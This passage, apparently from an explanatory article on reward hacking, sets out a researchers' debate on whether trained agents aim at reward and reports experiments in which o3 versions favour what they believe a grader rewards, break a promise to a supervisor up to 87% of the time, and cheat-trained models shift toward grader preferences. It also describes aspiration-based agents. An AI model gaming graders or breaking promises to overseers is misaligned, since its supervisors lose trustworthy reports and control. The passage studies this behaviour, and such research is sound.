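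In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that an agent that understands its situation well will tend to earn more by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects training to favour agents that aim at reward. Suppose a faulty checker rewards the wrong thing on 5 tasks out of 100. An agent that always does the task properly earns 95, while one that aims at reward and predicts the checker perfectly earns 100. If the checker made no mistakes, both would earn 100 and training would favour neither. An agent that aimed at reward but misjudged the checker on 10 tasks would earn only 90. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for very capable agents with imperfect rewards.

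Steve Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, preferred the weaker claim that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. After its first few successes, it might come to like completing the task, getting the reward, or both. If it mainly liked completing the task and understood how training worked, it might avoid experiences that would change that preference.

### Evidence from recent language models

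An agent can behave well for the wrong reason, so watching what it does is often not enough to judge it. One test Çağatan and Zhao used measures whether an agent resists interruption, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored excellently. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that triggers the interruption for an object to collect and walked straight onto it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two motives. They trained two copies of a language model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the *grader*, the program that scores the model's answers, gives higher scores to one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the two styles. If each copy then writes code in the style it learned the grader scores higher, the language model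 is sensitive to what it believes will be rewarded. The researchers first checked the method on language models they had trained to please a particular party, and it mostly identified the right party.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the trend was weaker and less certain on some of the tasks. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no mention of the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

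In another experiment, o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
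|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. So believing that the grader wanted the task finished hardly changed its behaviour, while believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. An honest agent would have kept its promise in both cases.

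Training a language model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite findings about the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. During training, the model increasingly distinguished environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were hard, and it earned less reward when researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader.

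These results are evidence against Turner's expectation that reward will be at most a minor motive, at least for language models before safety training. They fit better with his account of how motives form. He wrote that an agent could come to care about reward if it was already thinking about reward when the reward arrived. A language model is trained on a lot of text about tests and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so it can have such thoughts from the start. He also noted that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward more than thoughts about any one task, since all the tasks involve reward.

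The experiments can't show whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Not all cheating comes from a calculation about reward, either. The language models in Gui's study searched for answers in an environment that contained none, as you would expect from a habit that had been rewarded in training, though they may also have believed that the search could succeed.

### Aiming for a set amount

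Reward hacking does the most damage when an agent maximises a flawed reward. *Aspiration-based* agents instead act so that their expected total reward equals an amount the designer chooses. The amount is an exact target rather than a minimum, because an agent could meet a minimum by maximising.

Suppose a garden robot should give a flower bed 5 litres of water, and the most it could give is 10 litres on average. It could toss a coin each day and give either as much as possible or nothing. The average would be right, but the bed would be flooded or dry every day. A better method avoids such extremes:

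1. For each action, work out the lowest and the highest expected total that could follow.
2. If the target lies within an action's range, that action is suitable and the target stays the same.
3. Otherwise, choose at random between an action that gives too little and one that gives too much, with probabilities that make the average right.
4. When the result of the action is known, move the target to the same relative position in the new range.

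If turning on the tap can lead to anything from 4 to 10 litres, the target of 5 is one-sixth of the way up the range. The water pressure then turns out to be high, which makes the range 6 to 12 litres, or low, which makes it 2 to 8, with equal probability. One-sixth of the way up is now 7 litres or 3 litres, which average 5. The expected total will be exactly 5 litres if the robot's model is correct, the target is attainable and the task is certain to end.

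No ordinary reward expresses this goal, because the goal breaks the independence axiom. A coin toss between too little and too much can meet the target on average, even though neither option meets it alone. A limit on average energy use also breaks the axiom.

The agent gives up everything above the target, even where more would be better. A chess program that aimed for an average of half a point per game would throw away games it could win. The designer also has to know the right target in advance. And the method takes no less computation than maximising, because the agent has to find the lowest possible totals as well as the highest.

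A target also doesn't specify how the agent should reach it. In the small version of the boat race, a boat that aimed for 40 points could get them by racing for 20 steps or by circling for 40. It would have no reason to circle forever, but it might never cross the finish line unless the designer added a rule for choosing between racing and circling.
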